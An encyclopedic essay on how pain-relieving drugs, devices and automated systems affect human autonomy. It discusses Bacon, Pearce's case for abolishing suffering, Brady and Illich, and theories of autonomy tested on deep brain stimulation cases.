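# Human autonomy and technology that relieves suffering

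## The question and the terms it needs

The relation between human autonomy and technology that relieves suffering is a subject in ethics and the philosophy of technology. It concerns how drugs, devices and automated systems that relieve pain, illness and drudgery affect people's control over their own lives. Relieving suffering is among the best reasons for building powerful tools, and it can increase that control, since someone whose pain stops can sleep, work and make plans again. But a tool good enough to give that relief may also take over much of what its user decides and does. Because the same tool may do both, it is difficult to say where help ends and takeover begins.

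The promise of a life without disease and toil dates from the beginnings of modern science. In Francis Bacon's utopian story *New Atlantis*, published in 1627, a college of researchers called Salomon's House seeks the causes of things in order to enlarge "the bounds of Human Empire". Its fellows keep chambers of treated air that cure diseases, baths that restore the body, and a "Water of Paradise" that prolongs life. Thomas More's *Utopia* had offered the poor only a fair share of the little there was. According to the commentary *The New Atlantis of Francis Bacon*, Bacon expected applied science to multiply wealth and shorten the list of diseases that doctors thought incurable. A decade later, René Descartes looked forward to countless devices that would let people enjoy the fruits of the earth without effort. He cared even more about health, and thought that enough knowledge of causes might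 free people from endless illnesses of body and mind, perhaps even from the infirmities of age. Shapin (2000) notes in *Descartes the doctor* that Descartes repeatedly named better medicine as a major aim of his philosophy, and he expected to live a very long time by taking his own advice.

This confidence lasted well into the nineteenth century. Franssen, van de Poel and colleagues (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, date the turn to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that bans machines for fear that they will keep improving until they replace humankind. Technology still had defenders, who have always claimed that it brings more than comfort. Ian Barbour, in the Gifford Lectures' *Views of Technology*, reports their case at length before criticising it. They argue that power over nature gives people more choices, as when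 birth control lets a couple choose the size and timing of their family. Barbour also reports an argument from the engineer Samuel Florman that any critic has to answer, which is that turning away from new technology means declaring oneself satisfied with the present amount of hunger and disease.

### Suffering, agency and autonomy

Suffering is distress that a person experiences as a threat to herself or her life. It often comes from physical pain, but a father whose child has gone missing suffers without any injury. Pain also does not always cause suffering. A runner in the last mile of a race hurts but may not suffer, and the same backache can be a nuisance to someone who expects it to pass in a week and a source of suffering to someone who believes it will end her career. So there is more than one way to relieve suffering. A doctor can remove the sensation, or an employer can remove the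 threat by keeping the job open. It is also possible to change how the person feels about the sensation and the threat without changing either.

Agency is the capacity to form aims and act on them effectively. Exhaustion can damage the ability to form aims, as when a patient no longer wants anything beyond the next hour's rest. Agency can also fail when actions have no effect, as when a tenant keeps writing to a landlord who throws the letters away. People can exercise agency through tools or other people, so a telephone or a reliable friend extends the agency of someone who cannot leave the house.

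Autonomy is governing one's life by aims and values that are one's own. It differs from agency, the power to act effectively. A cult recruit who runs a busy office and raises large sums has a good deal of agency, but her aims may well not be her own. A bedridden man who decides which treatments to accept and who may visit him has little agency but firm control over the direction of his life. Philosophers disagree about whether an aim is a person's own because she endorses it on reflection, because of how she came to have it, or for some other reason. The everyday idea of autonomy is enough to state the problem that a technology can make people more effective while weakening their control over which aims they pursue.

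### Three complaints

People who object that a technology has made them dependent or taken away their freedom may mean quite different things. Barbour quotes two critics who write of "our enslavement to the machine", which could cover any of the following complaints.

*I can no longer do it myself.* A driver who has followed spoken directions for ten years cannot find her way across her own town without them. She still chooses where to go, and nobody can send her anywhere else, but she has lost the ability to navigate on her own and will notice when the device fails.

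A person can stop making decisions that he is perfectly able to make. For example, a man might let his sister choose his flat, his holidays and eventually his job. People do not always regret this. Florman holds that many workers prefer the comfortable monotony of routine to the pressure of decision and accountability, and he may be right about a good number of them. One of the central questions in this subject is whether a person who is glad to be rid of a decision has still lost something.

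*Someone else could overrule me.* A patient has an implanted drug pump whose settings the manufacturer can change remotely. The company never changes them, and she has set her own doses for years. She objects that she can do so only because the company allows it. C. S. Lewis had a similar worry. In a line that Barbour uses as an epigraph, he wrote that what we call man's power over nature is really a power that some people exercise over others, with nature as the instrument.

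Bacon's story contains the same worry, though Bacon does not present it as one. The islanders receive cures but have no say in which ones. The fellows of Salomon's House meet to decide which of their inventions to publish, and they swear an oath to conceal the rest. They reveal some of the concealed inventions to the state and keep others from it. The notes to Spedding's edition of *New Atlantis* reproduce the Latin version, which has "King or Senate" where the English has "the State", so even the island's rulers learn only what the fellows choose to tell them.

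The main reason to distinguish these complaints is that they call for different remedies. Someone who has lost an ability needs practice or a spare device, while someone who has stopped deciding needs to be given the decisions again. Neither remedy helps the patient with the pump, who needs a law, a contract or a lock on the settings. Arguments about experts often shift between these complaints. Florman thinks that citizens cannot inform themselves adequately about questions such as radioactive waste and should rely on specialists. Barbour replies that the most important form of freedom is taking part in the decisions that affect our lives, which concerns the loss of deciding. He adds that people with power seldom use it objectively when their own interests are at stake, so society must always have controls over the controllers. This second point concerns being overruled, and it would hold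 even if the specialists had so far judged every case correctly.

### Whether tools are neutral

A common reply to such complaints is that a tool is only a tool, and that people should focus on how they use it. Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry makes the same point with GPS, which began as an aid to launching nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. In *Technology and Neutrality*, Heyndels (2023) cites both and states the view precisely as the claim that, necessarily, technological artefacts do not embody moral values. Because this claim covers every possible artefact, critics can accept that hammers are neutral and still refute it with one possible artefact that is not. They offer gas chambers, speed bumps, and city benches with spikes to keep homeless people off as counterexamples.

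The philosopher Joseph Pitt has given the fullest defence of neutrality. He argues that if artefacts had values in them, we could identify those values by observation, and since we cannot, artefacts have none. Pitt takes a value to be somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, and artefacts cannot endorse anything. Miller (2021), in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, objects that this definition risks deciding the matter in advance. Heyndels agrees, and adds that a value is the thing endorsed, such as fairness or loyalty, and not the act of endorsing it. He also replies to Pitt that listing a hammer's mass, shape and material does not yet describe it as a hammer, because an artefact is a thing that people make in order to do something. Investigators can find out what an artefact is for, much as biologists find out what an organ is for, and can thereby find the values that went into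 it. Heyndels counts an artefact's harmful functions too, even if nobody intended them.

Franssen and colleagues report that most philosophers of technology side with the critics. The neutral view still appeals to people outside philosophy. John Danaher (2017), writing for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, suggests one reason is that it seems to absolve inventors of responsibility for what their inventions do.

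For technologies that relieve suffering, however, whether a tool changes its user's aims is a more pressing question than whether it embodies a moral value. Postphenomenologists, who study how technologies mediate between people and the world, hold that a tool's design affects which actions people see as possible and which they see as desirable. A tool can have this effect without a will of its own, by making some things easy and others hard. For example, mechanical ventilators could keep patients breathing when their brains showed no activity and had no chance of recovery. People then had to devise the concept of brain death, which changed how they thought about dying.

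The hammer is also a poor model for a system that adjusts itself to its user. Recommender systems on shopping sites and social media use data about each person's past behaviour to select what she sees, and Franssen and colleagues observe that users often cannot tell what aims guide the selection. A defender of neutrality can accept all these examples and still reasonably insist that people do the choosing. But a user's aims could drift as she used a tool that was neutral in Pitt's sense, so its neutrality offers little reassurance.

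### Five arrangements

One case, changed step by step, will test these ideas. A teacher has severe chronic pain. She has cut her hours and given up most of what she did outside school, and she cannot manage her own housework. Suppose she could have any of the following, each of which keeps the relief that the earlier ones provide.

1. A device stops the pain. It does nothing else.
2. A system does, on her instruction, chores that she cannot do. It carries the shopping and cleans the flat when she tells it to.
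3. The system plans her days and answers her mail unless she objects. Each morning she can look through the plan and change it, and whatever she leaves alone goes ahead.
4. The system decides what she works on and whom she sees, and it is usually right. It moves her from examination classes to writing a textbook and lets an old friendship lapse, and when she looks back a year later she generally agrees that she would have chosen worse.
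5. The system adjusts her mood so that she is content with whatever it decides.

Most people accept the first arrangement and reject the last. The question is what changes in between.

Different things change at different steps. While the system waits for instructions, it does only what the teacher asks. Once it acts unless she objects, her silence counts as a yes, whether she approves, is tired, or has not read the plan. When it chooses her work and the people she spends time with, her objection no longer settles the matter, although its good record means that she might often do worse by insisting. Once it adjusts her mood, her contentment is no longer evidence that the arrangement is good for her, because she would tell a friend the same thing about it whatever the system had decided.

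The three complaints also do not appear in a fixed order down the list. The teacher loses no ability when the chores are done for her, since she could not do them anyway, but a few years of ready-made plans might leave her unable to organise a week. The possibility of being overruled can be present from the start. If the maker of the pain device can switch it off remotely, the maker can bring her pain back, and the bare description of the device does not specify whether anyone has that power.

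Distress may well keep falling through the last case on the list, where the teacher whose mood the system adjusts may be the least unhappy of all. If distress is the only thing that matters, there is no reason to stop short of that arrangement. Anyone who rejects the arrangement therefore has to name what else she wants to protect.

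## What suffering does to agency, and whether all of it should go

The device that stops the teacher's pain, the first of the five arrangements, would restore much of the life she has lost to pain. This does not mean that people would be better off with no suffering at all, and some writers who favour relieving pain think people would lose something important without any suffering.

### How suffering damages agency

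In *The Nature of Suffering and the Goals of Medicine*, the American physician Eric Cassell (1982) described suffering as involving a threat to the intactness of the whole person, not only the mind. A person also has a body, a past, a family, roles such as doctor or mother, habits, private hopes and an expected future, and damage to any of these can cause suffering.

His main case is a 35-year-old sculptor whose breast cancer had spread. Her doctors were competent and kind, but their treatment made her suffer as much as the disease did. Nobody had warned her how badly radiation would disfigure her breast. A tumour above her collarbone weakened the hand she sculpted with. When her thigh bone broke, her doctors delayed treatment while they argued in front of her about whether to pin her hip. Each time the cancer responded to therapy she began to hope, and then a new symptom appeared, until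 she was afraid to hope because another failure would hurt more. Her illness therefore damaged both parts of agency, because the weak hand stopped her from acting on her aims and the fear of hope made it hard to form any.

Cassell saw the gap between pain and suffering in other patients too. One controlled the pain in her leg with small doses of codeine while she believed it was sciatica, but needed much more once she learned it came from cancer. People with kidney stones may writhe in pain and still say they are not suffering, because they know what the pain is. Patients with terminal cancer often suffered less once their doctors showed them that the pain could be controlled. Many then put up with the same pain without medication because they preferred the pain to the side effects.

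Cassell concluded that suffering depends on what people expect. A patient may suffer because she thinks the pain will overwhelm her if it continues, even though it hasn't yet. So losing control can cause suffering as well as result from it, and giving a patient some control may relieve her suffering even when the pain stays. Cassell's evidence is clinical observation, with one case described at length and no counts, so it shows how suffering can damage agency but not how often it does. *What We Mean When We Talk About Suffering (2019)* criticises his model as obscure and instead proposes two necessary conditions for suffering, a loss of one's sense of self and a negative feeling, both of which the sculptor he described meets.

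The philosopher Jennifer Corns ties suffering even more closely to agency by defining it as significant disruption of agency. Michael Brady (2022), in *Suffering as Experiential*, rejects this definition with the example of falling in love. New lovers cannot think straight, lose their appetite and neglect their friends, so their agency is significantly disrupted, yet they are blissfully happy. Brady adds that pain is bad because it hurts. He thinks lost agency no more explains what is bad about being in pain than does the money that chronic pain costs Britain's health service.

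Brady seems right about this, and it limits the argument from agency. A dying man with no plans left has as strong a claim to morphine as the sculptor does. Suffering is worth relieving because it hurts, and the damage it does to agency is a further reason to relieve it.

Extreme pain can also set a person's will against her own aims, and torture is the clearest case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Torture* credits the philosopher David Sussman with the most detailed account of what is wrong with it. In *What's Wrong with Torture?* (2005), Sussman argues that the torturer forces his victim to collude against himself. The pain and the desperate wish to end it are the victim's own, but he can end it only by giving the torturer what the torturer wants. He feels both powerless and complicit in what is happening to him. The political theorist Maureen Ramsay, quoted in the blog post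 *Maureen Ramsay on torture*, infers from such accounts that the relationship between torturer and victim makes an act torture, however intense the pain is.

Only part of Sussman's argument applies to illness, because illness involves no torturer. A patient in agony betrays nobody when she gives in. But suppose a man has decided to stay awake for his daughter's visit, and when the pain peaks he demands the dose that will put him to sleep. He still wants to see her. His wish for relief is just as much his own, but acting on it would keep him from a plan he cares about more. A drug that dulled the pain and left him awake would let him carry out that plan.

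### Pearce's case for abolishing suffering

The British philosopher David Pearce thinks that relief should extend beyond severe pain to all suffering. In 1995, he recalls in *The Abolitionist Project* (Pearce, 2009), he published an online manifesto that called for biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. The manifesto predicted that the world's last unpleasant experience would be an event with a precise date. He gave the full argument in talks that appear on his website as *The Abolitionist Project* (HedWeb, 2007), and a restatement under his name (Pearce, 2026) answers some later objections.

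Pearce begins with the premise that better circumstances will never be enough. He argues that each person has a partly heritable level of well-being and tends to return to it after good and bad events, so neither wealth nor social reform can keep people above it for long. Twin studies can show that genes explain some of the differences between people's moods, but not that circumstances make no lasting difference. Pearce himself allows that prolonged, uncontrollable stress may lower a person's level, so reforms that prevent it could have lasting benefits. His premise is plausible if it means that reform alone cannot abolish suffering, but doubtful if it means that reform does little.

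His second premise is that changing the brain can achieve what changing the world cannot. He considers electrodes that stimulate the brain's pleasure centres but rejects them for now, because people in uniform bliss would stop responding to their surroundings and would not want to raise children. Better drugs might work, but everyone would have to take them from birth. He prefers genetic changes, modelled on the small minority of people who are naturally very cheerful and also energetic, productive and responsive to events. He wants to raise the whole range of human feeling, so that people would still have better and worse moments but even the worst would be pleasant. People could also keep their existing preferences, such as preferring Mozart to Beethoven.

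This proposal differs from the last of the five arrangements, in which a system makes the teacher content with whatever it decides. Pearce's descendants would still feel worse about a bad decision than about a good one, and could use the difference to choose. But their parents would have chosen their range of feeling before they were born. Pearce replies that parents already choose a child's first language and religious upbringing without the child's consent, and that the objection would also forbid correcting inherited diseases. That is a fair answer about consent, although an adult can leave a religion more easily than she can change her genome.

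The proposal also depends on the premise that the useful functions of suffering can be replaced. Pain warns of injury, and anxiety keeps people away from danger. Pearce holds that painless signals could in principle do every such job, or that machines could do it for us. His proof of concept is Jo Cameron, a retired schoolteacher with a rare mutation who, in his account, has never had anxiety or depression and lives an ordinary, competent life. He also says that she breaks bones without noticing. If so, she is evidence that a person can live well without much pain, but nothing has replaced the warning that pain would give her. The premise may still be true, since it requires only that a substitute be possible, but nobody should give up the pain signal before a substitute works.

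Pearce argues that people who acquire the power to end agony acquire the duty to use it. His moral premise does not depend on utilitarianism, the view that only well-being matters, and he accepts that art, friendship and justice are valuable. But agony takes priority over everything else while it lasts, so someone who has caught her hand in a door gives "short shrift" to a reminder of the finer things in life. One's own agony is no more important than a stranger's, so if it is wrong for me to be in agony, it is wrong for anyone. Pearce also predicts that parents will bring about the abolition of suffering by choosing cheerful children, though he concedes that this part of the argument is not rigorous.

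Pearce's argument is weakest where it moves from agony to everything unpleasant. In the 2026 restatement, suffering includes any experience with a negative feel, from the sculptor's despair to the disappointment of losing a chess game. Agony plausibly overrides other concerns, but disappointment does not, and a chess player who is sorry to have lost may see no reason to be cured of it. Pearce can reply that disappointment is still bad and that we would lose nothing by replacing it with a good substitute, though his critics dispute the second claim.

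### Suffering and strength of character

In *Suffering and Virtue* (2018), Brady argues at length that suffering has vital roles in a good life. He counts a person as suffering when she has an unpleasant experience and actively wants it to stop. This definition is broader than Cassell's because it can include the pain of a badly stubbed toe, which doesn't threaten a person's life or sense of self. Brady argues that people need suffering to develop virtues of strength, such as fortitude, and virtues of vulnerability, such as humility and compassion. He also argues that suffering can itself be a good motive, as when the pain of remorse moves someone to apologise.

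Nancy Snow, a philosopher who commented on the book, doubted that meaningless suffering builds strength. She thought that people who see no meaning in their suffering are more likely to sink into apathy, despair or resentment, and that torturers and abusers inflict pain to cause this. Brady (2021), in *Response to Commentators on Suffering and Virtue*, accepts much of this, but replies that some people find meaning in their suffering only later, after they have grown, and that the greatest strength may even require suffering that seems meaningless at the time. He does not claim that suffering is enough for growth. A sick person may also need reliable information about her disease, for example, and Brady thinks it is often unfair to blame people who do not grow.

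Cassell describes something similar in clinical practice. An athlete who can no longer run may take up another sport, and a bereaved parent may rebuild a life, but people often recover with help from others who lend them strength for a time. He grants that suffering is good for some people to some degree.

None of this is a reason to leave a particular patient in pain. If fortitude requires some experience of suffering, ordinary life supplies plenty, and a doctor who treats someone's nerve pain leaves most of that other suffering in place. Brady's claim that suffering is necessary is only a reason not to remove all of it. It might not even be a reason to keep any of what Cassell calls suffering, because people could perhaps learn fortitude from smaller troubles that never threaten to destroy them.

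Pearce answers that low mood makes people helpless while high spirits make them more robust. He adds that people who grow after a trauma do so in spite of it, and that his programme would still allow effort and voluntary hardship. He cites no study for the claim about trauma, and it fits poorly with Cassell's examples, such as the athlete who would not have looked for another sport without the injury. Still, people do not need cancer to become patient and brave if they can do so by training for a mountain or raising a difficult child.

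The argument about remorse is harder for Pearce to answer. Brady imagines someone who has done a terrible wrong and feels only mild guilt. He says her response is inadequate because an appropriate one would hurt enough for her to want it to end. Corns objects that wanting remorse to end can lead a person to harden her heart instead of making amends. Brady replies that remorse she did not mind would be too weak to keep the wrong in her thoughts or to overcome her selfishness.

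Pearce would give the wrongdoer a painless analogue of guilt that makes her apologise and pay for the damage. If remorse matters only because of what it leads people to do, the analogue is as good as guilt and probably safer. But many victims want the wrongdoer to be sorry as well as to compensate them, and they may doubt that she is sorry if she has felt only a slight drop in happiness. Pearce could call this wish a habit that a happier society would outgrow. He may be right, but he would then be changing what people value as well as how they feel.

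### The ability to bear pain

In *Medical Nemesis* (1975), Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, argued that traditional cultures taught people to endure pain by giving it a meaning and a place in life, whereas modern medicine treats it as a technical fault for professionals to fix. He worried that this changes a whole culture. People come to see every pain as curable, which in his view makes it harder to bear. They demand more treatment, lose their grandparents' habits of endurance, and become less able to face the pain that medicine cannot remove.

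Cassell's cases support half of this argument. Whether the woman with leg pain could bear it depended on what she thought it meant, as Illich would expect, and the sculptor suffered partly because her doctors attended to her tumours and told her so little. But the patients with terminal cancer could often do without relief once they had seen that it was available, which counts against the claim that pain is harder to bear when people believe it can be controlled. This may be because they could decide for themselves when to use the treatment, whereas Illich was writing about people who wait for professionals to remove their pain.

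Illich's complaint could be true of a society without giving a doctor a reason to withhold a drug. Endurance is an ability that a culture passes on over generations, and leaving one patient's toothache untreated does little to preserve it. His argument works better against the ambition to make all pain a medical matter, and against doctors who offer only drugs. A hospital could address much of his complaint by treating the pain and also explaining it, keeping the patient's family close, and helping her decide what to do with the time she has.

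A defender of abolition can say that the ability to bear pain is worth having only while there is pain to bear. This argument works only if the relief never fails. People who depended on a daily drug and had lost that ability would be in serious trouble if the supply stopped. Pearce prefers genetic change to lifelong medication, which partly answers the objection because genetic changes don't depend on a supply. But this answer applies only once his programme is complete. During the decades of partial relief before then, people would still feel pain and might be less able to bear it.

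### Love, desire and the possibility of loss

Pope Leo XIV makes a different objection in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, signed on 15 May 2026. Discussing human limits, he says it is right to relieve suffering, but holds that love and desire cannot exist without the possibility of suffering. He also warns of technological dominance. Catholic World Report's *Full Text of Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) describes the encyclical as developing the Church's social teaching in light of artificial intelligence.

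A parent who loves a child would be devastated by the child's illness, and that vulnerability is part of the love. Cassell observed that people can suffer enormously at the distress of someone they love, even when nothing is wrong with their own bodies. A technology that made it impossible for a mother to suffer would therefore have to change how she felt about her child. Desire seems to bring a similar risk, since anyone who wants something badly may fail to get it.

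Leo's claim is about the possibility of suffering, so it does not require anyone to be suffering now. A surgeon who gives a widow an anaesthetic for her broken hip does not lessen her love for her husband. Treating grief can also be consistent with the claim. A widower who has not eaten or left his bed for months may need medicine before he can look after his children or even think about his wife, and he will still miss her when he is better. The claim is an objection to a treatment that would have let him lose her without minding.

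Pearce says that Buddhists try to end suffering by extinguishing desire, but that biotechnology could abolish suffering while people went on wanting all sorts of things. This seems possible for many desires. Someone can find their preferred restaurant closed and happily go to another. A being with high well-being could also have ambitious plans and work hard at them, because success would still feel better than failure.

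Love is the harder case. Suppose a mother in Pearce's future loses her son, and her mood falls from bliss to ordinary contentment. She did everything she could to save him, and would give anything to have him back. Pearce can say that she loved him, because love is a matter of what she valued and did. Brady would say that her grief is inadequate, since he thinks the death of a loved one calls for feelings that a person minds considerably. People who side with Brady may think that being badly hurt by such a loss is part of loving someone, even if grief isn't useful.

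The mother's behavior probably cannot settle the disagreement, because both sides can describe a mother who behaves perfectly. Still, parents who were offered such a change for themselves would have a serious reason to refuse it, and they could consistently do so while accepting a cure for their migraines.

### Suffering that disables and difficulty that people value

All three critics can therefore accept the teacher's pain device. Their arguments, as far as they succeed, apply to plans to remove every limit or every capacity to be hurt. Pearce partly agrees with them in the 2026 restatement, where he says he wants to eliminate involuntary agony and leave difficulty alone. This fits badly with his definition of suffering as any experience with a negative feel, because difficulty is often unpleasant. A student stuck on a proof feels frustrated, and a climber near the summit is cold and frightened.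 To leave such difficulties alone, he would have to leave some unpleasant experiences in place.

Suffering that disables a person is different from difficulty that is part of something she values. The teacher's pain disables her and isn't part of anything she cares about. Marking a clumsy essay by a pupil who is beginning to improve may be tiring and sometimes discouraging, but it is part of teaching, which she cares about. A device that removed the pain would let her do more of what she values, but one that made her indifferent to whether the pupil improved would take away part of what she values, even if she felt better.

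The intensity of a pain does not show whether it is part of something the person values. Cassell notes that the pain of childbirth can be extremely severe and that women may still find it rewarding, while a much milder pain of unknown origin can cause great distress. An observer cannot tell from the type of experience either. One woman may want to give birth without drugs, while another may find the same pain pointless and want it relieved, and neither is mistaken about childbirth. Cassell advised doctors that the only way to learn whether someone is suffering is to ask them, and the same is true of whether a difficulty is part of what they value.

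Some suffering is disabling but also part of something a person values. Grief is part of love, and it can leave a person unable to get out of bed. A composer may believe that her depression is the source of her music even though it has kept her from writing for a year. In such cases, relief should restore the person's ability to act while preserving as much as possible of what she cares about, and she may need some relief before she can judge how far it should go. Much everyday pain, such as a mild toothache, is neither disabling nor part of anything worth having, and no argument here gives a reason to keep it.

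## Four accounts of autonomy, tested on patients with brain implants

A depressed composer may need some relief before she can decide how much she wants, so the treatment will already have changed how she thinks when she decides. This is usually harmless, because she thinks more clearly than before. But a treatment could give someone wishes she would never have had without it, and her doctors would then need to know whether those wishes were hers. Philosophers have developed four main accounts of what makes a wish, or a life, a person's own.

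Deep brain stimulation provides a practical test of these accounts. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered stimulator, whose current can ease tremor, stiffness or pain. The current occasionally also changes what patients want, so the same person may answer a question differently depending on whether the stimulator is on.

### Endorsing one's own desires

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their desires. A smoker's desire for a cigarette is a first-order desire. She may also want her wish to stay healthy, and not her craving, to determine what she does, which Frankfurt called a second-order volition. Later writers turned his work on free will into the hierarchical account of autonomy. As *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*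 defines it, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire that moves her only if she has a second-order volition that it should move her.

Frankfurt illustrated the idea with two drug addicts whose cravings are equally strong. One hates his addiction and fights it, but always fails. The other is glad of it, and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade. Both take the drug, but only the willing addict acts on a desire he wants to act on.

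Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order volition is only another desire. If a craving needs an endorsement before it counts as the person's own, the endorsement seems to need one too, and so on without end. If the series can stop at the endorsement, Frankfurt has to explain why it could not have stopped at the craving.

Frankfurt replied that a person can commit herself decisively to a desire, after which she has no reason to go on asking, just as someone who has checked a sum and sees no reason to doubt the result can stop checking. In later work he described the stopping point as satisfaction, meaning that the person has no urge to change the way she is. This ends the regress, but a person may have no urge to change because she has thought hard about her life, because she is worn out, or because somebody has sedated her. Frankfurt accepted this consequence, at least for moral responsibility.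 He held that if a person is wholeheartedly behind what she does, it does not matter how she came to be that way.

### Wants trimmed to fit

What philosophers now call adaptive preferences are wants that people adjust, usually without noticing, to fit what is available. For example, a girl in a village with no school for girls may grow up with no wish to read. The philosopher Jon Elster studied such preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), taking as his model Aesop's fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour.

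Adaptive preferences are a bigger problem for Frankfurt's account than for the others because second-order volitions can adapt too. The girl may become a woman who does not want to read and is glad not to be the sort of woman who does. Her desires agree at every level, as Frankfurt requires, but they agree because she grew up with so little. In the other three accounts, autonomy depends on more than her present state of mind, so they might at least reveal the problem.

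Distrusting every want that fits a person's circumstances would be a mistake. A pianist who loses two fingers and takes up composing has also adjusted her wants to what she can do, but after ten years it would be absurd to say that her love of composing is not her own. Elster therefore distinguished the trimming of desires that happens without a person's awareness from the deliberate reshaping of them. Outsiders often find it hard to tell which has happened.

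Illness also produces adaptive preferences. After years of pain, the teacher in the five arrangements might sincerely say that she no longer cares about walking in the hills. If a device stops the pain and she takes up walking again, her indifference was probably an adaptation. If she still prefers to stay at home, she may simply have changed. Relief can therefore help reveal what someone wants, provided that the device treats the pain without directly changing her preferences.

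### How a desire arose

In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), the political philosopher John Christman counts a desire as a person's own if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. He also requires that nothing has disabled her capacity to reflect on that process, and that her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception. A woman from the village without a school might well reject the process that left her indifferent to reading, once she understood it.

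But people often value things they acquired in ways they deplore. Suppose a surgeon's father bullied her into medicine. She would have resisted the bullying if she could, yet she loves surgery and would not give it up. To handle such cases, Christman revised his test in *The Politics of Persons* (2009). He now asks whether the person would feel alienated from the desire, and want to disown it, if she reflected on how she came to have it. The surgeon would not, so by this test her love of surgery is her own.

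A critic can still object that people judge their histories by standards those histories gave them, so sufficiently thorough indoctrination would produce someone who approves of it. Christman answers that the reflection must itself be free of distorting influences, and that its result should hold up over time and in different conditions. This is reasonable, but it leaves much unsettled about which influences distort, since a drug that lifts despair and a drug that dulls thinking both affect a patient's reflection.

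One experiment shows why someone would want a historical condition. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) recounts how the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in a gay man with suicidal depression in 1972. The implant had a non-sexual purpose, but Heath decided to test whether pleasurable stimulation would lead the man to have sex with a female prostitute. If the stimulation had given the man lasting new desires and he had been content with them, he would have passed Frankfurt's test. Whether he passed Christman's would have depended on what he thought of how he had acquired them.

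### Abilities, options and independence

Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, focused more on whole lives than on single desires. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he gave three conditions for a person to be part author of her own life. She must have the mental abilities to form fairly complex intentions and plan how to carry them out. She must have an adequate range of options. And her choices must be free from coercion and manipulation by other people, which Raz called independence. To live autonomously, she must also use her mental abilities to choose how to live.

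Raz uses two examples to explain what he means by an adequate range of options. A man has fallen into a pit and cannot climb out. He has enough food, and can decide whether to eat now or later and whether to sleep or scratch his ear. A woman shares a small desert island with a fierce animal that hunts her day and night, so she can never think about anything but escaping it. The man's choices are all trivial and the woman's are all matters of life and death, so neither can be said to choose a way of life. Severe chronic pain can put people in a position much like the woman's.

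These conditions seem to make autonomy depend too much on luck. A prisoner who studies law at night and thinks carefully about which rules he will obey seems to govern himself better than an heir who drifts from one resort to another. Raz's defenders can answer by distinguishing an autonomous choice from an autonomous life. The prisoner makes his choices for his own reasons, but he cannot emigrate or bring up his children, so his life is less of his own making. Raz treated autonomy as a matter of degree, so he could accept this and still say that the prisoner has some autonomy.

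Raz can also deal with the woman who has no wish to read without deciding whether her indifference is authentic, because he can point to the missing school. But this focus on options makes his account crude when the options are all there and something has happened to the person.

### Social standing

In 2000 Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar published *Relational Autonomy*, a collection of feminist essays whose title became the name for a family of views. Relational theorists begin by observing that people learn to govern themselves through their relationships, and can lose confidence in their own judgement when others belittle or ignore them. Almost any philosopher could accept this as a claim about what causes autonomy. In *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006), Marina Oshana goes further and argues that a person's social standing is part of her autonomy itself. On her account, an autonomous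 person has real power and authority over the matters central to her life, and the people around her cannot simply take that control away.

Oshana describes a man who willingly becomes a slave. He has thought about the decision, nobody pressured him, and he is content. Even so, Oshana denies that he is autonomous, because his master now decides what happens to him.

Christman objects that this view disrespects people who knowingly choose a subordinate place. It implies that a woman who takes a vow of obedience after years of reflection lacks autonomy, however clearly she thought. The view might also invite paternalism, which is interfering with or replacing a person's choices for her own good. Officials who believed the woman was not autonomous could feel entitled to remove her from the convent. Relational theorists answer that her lack of autonomy is a fact about her situation and does not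 make her a fool. It gives others a reason to improve her situation, for example by making sure she can leave, but no reason to make decisions for her. Removing her by force would give her no more authority over her life than she had in the convent.

The reply answers the charge of paternalism well, but some of the disrespect remains, because the woman may think she is living exactly the life she chose, and Oshana has to tell her that someone else is directing it.

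### The patient who controlled the dial

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays sensation. She had received the implant for chronic pain and could adjust the strength of the current with a dial. Soon after the operation, she noticed that stimulation also gave her erotic sensations.

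According to the report excerpt on Mind Hacks, she found the effect strongest when she ran the stimulator continuously at three quarters of its maximum and added short bursts at full power. The stimulation never brought her to orgasm, and several times it disturbed her heart rhythm. At worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and hygiene. She developed an ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and often tampered with the device to get more current. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back. Over two years she developed frequent anxiety attacks and feelings of detachment from herself, and did almost nothing besides use the device. Portenoy and colleagues found that stimulation weakened and numbed the left side of her body and impaired her verbal abilities. They concluded that people can become addicted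 to deep brain stimulation.

She herself set the dial and asked to lose control of it. The quoted passage doesn't show whether the current was on when she asked. In *The Erotic Button*, an online retelling, chemicalmind writes that the patient's family took the device away and gave in when she demanded it back. The retelling also puts the electrode on the wrong side of her brain, so it is weak evidence for a detail like that.

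She closely resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. When she begged for help, she wanted some other desire to guide her, but she acted on the craving. Frankfurt's account gives a less clear answer about the times when she demanded the stimulator back. If she wholeheartedly endorsed her craving at those times, she was autonomous. More probably, she was always divided and had no firm second-order volition for her actions to follow. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* adopts a variant on which a person rationally endorses a desire only if she believes that its object is valuable or good for her. This variant gives a firmer answer, because she would hardly have begged to lose something she believed was good for her.

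She also wanted the experience more than she enjoyed it. chemicalmind quotes the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who sees a "massive explanatory gap" between a not very pleasant experience and her intense desire to repeat it. If he is right, how strongly a person desires something is poor evidence of how much they get from it, and a maker of such devices could not defend them by pointing out how much people use them.

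Christman can explain why the craving was not the patient's own without rejecting everything the electrode caused. She accepted the implant to be free of pain, and would have had no reason to disown that relief. The craving was a side effect that she had not sought and repeatedly tried to escape. On reflection she would very likely have disowned it, even though the same current produced both effects.

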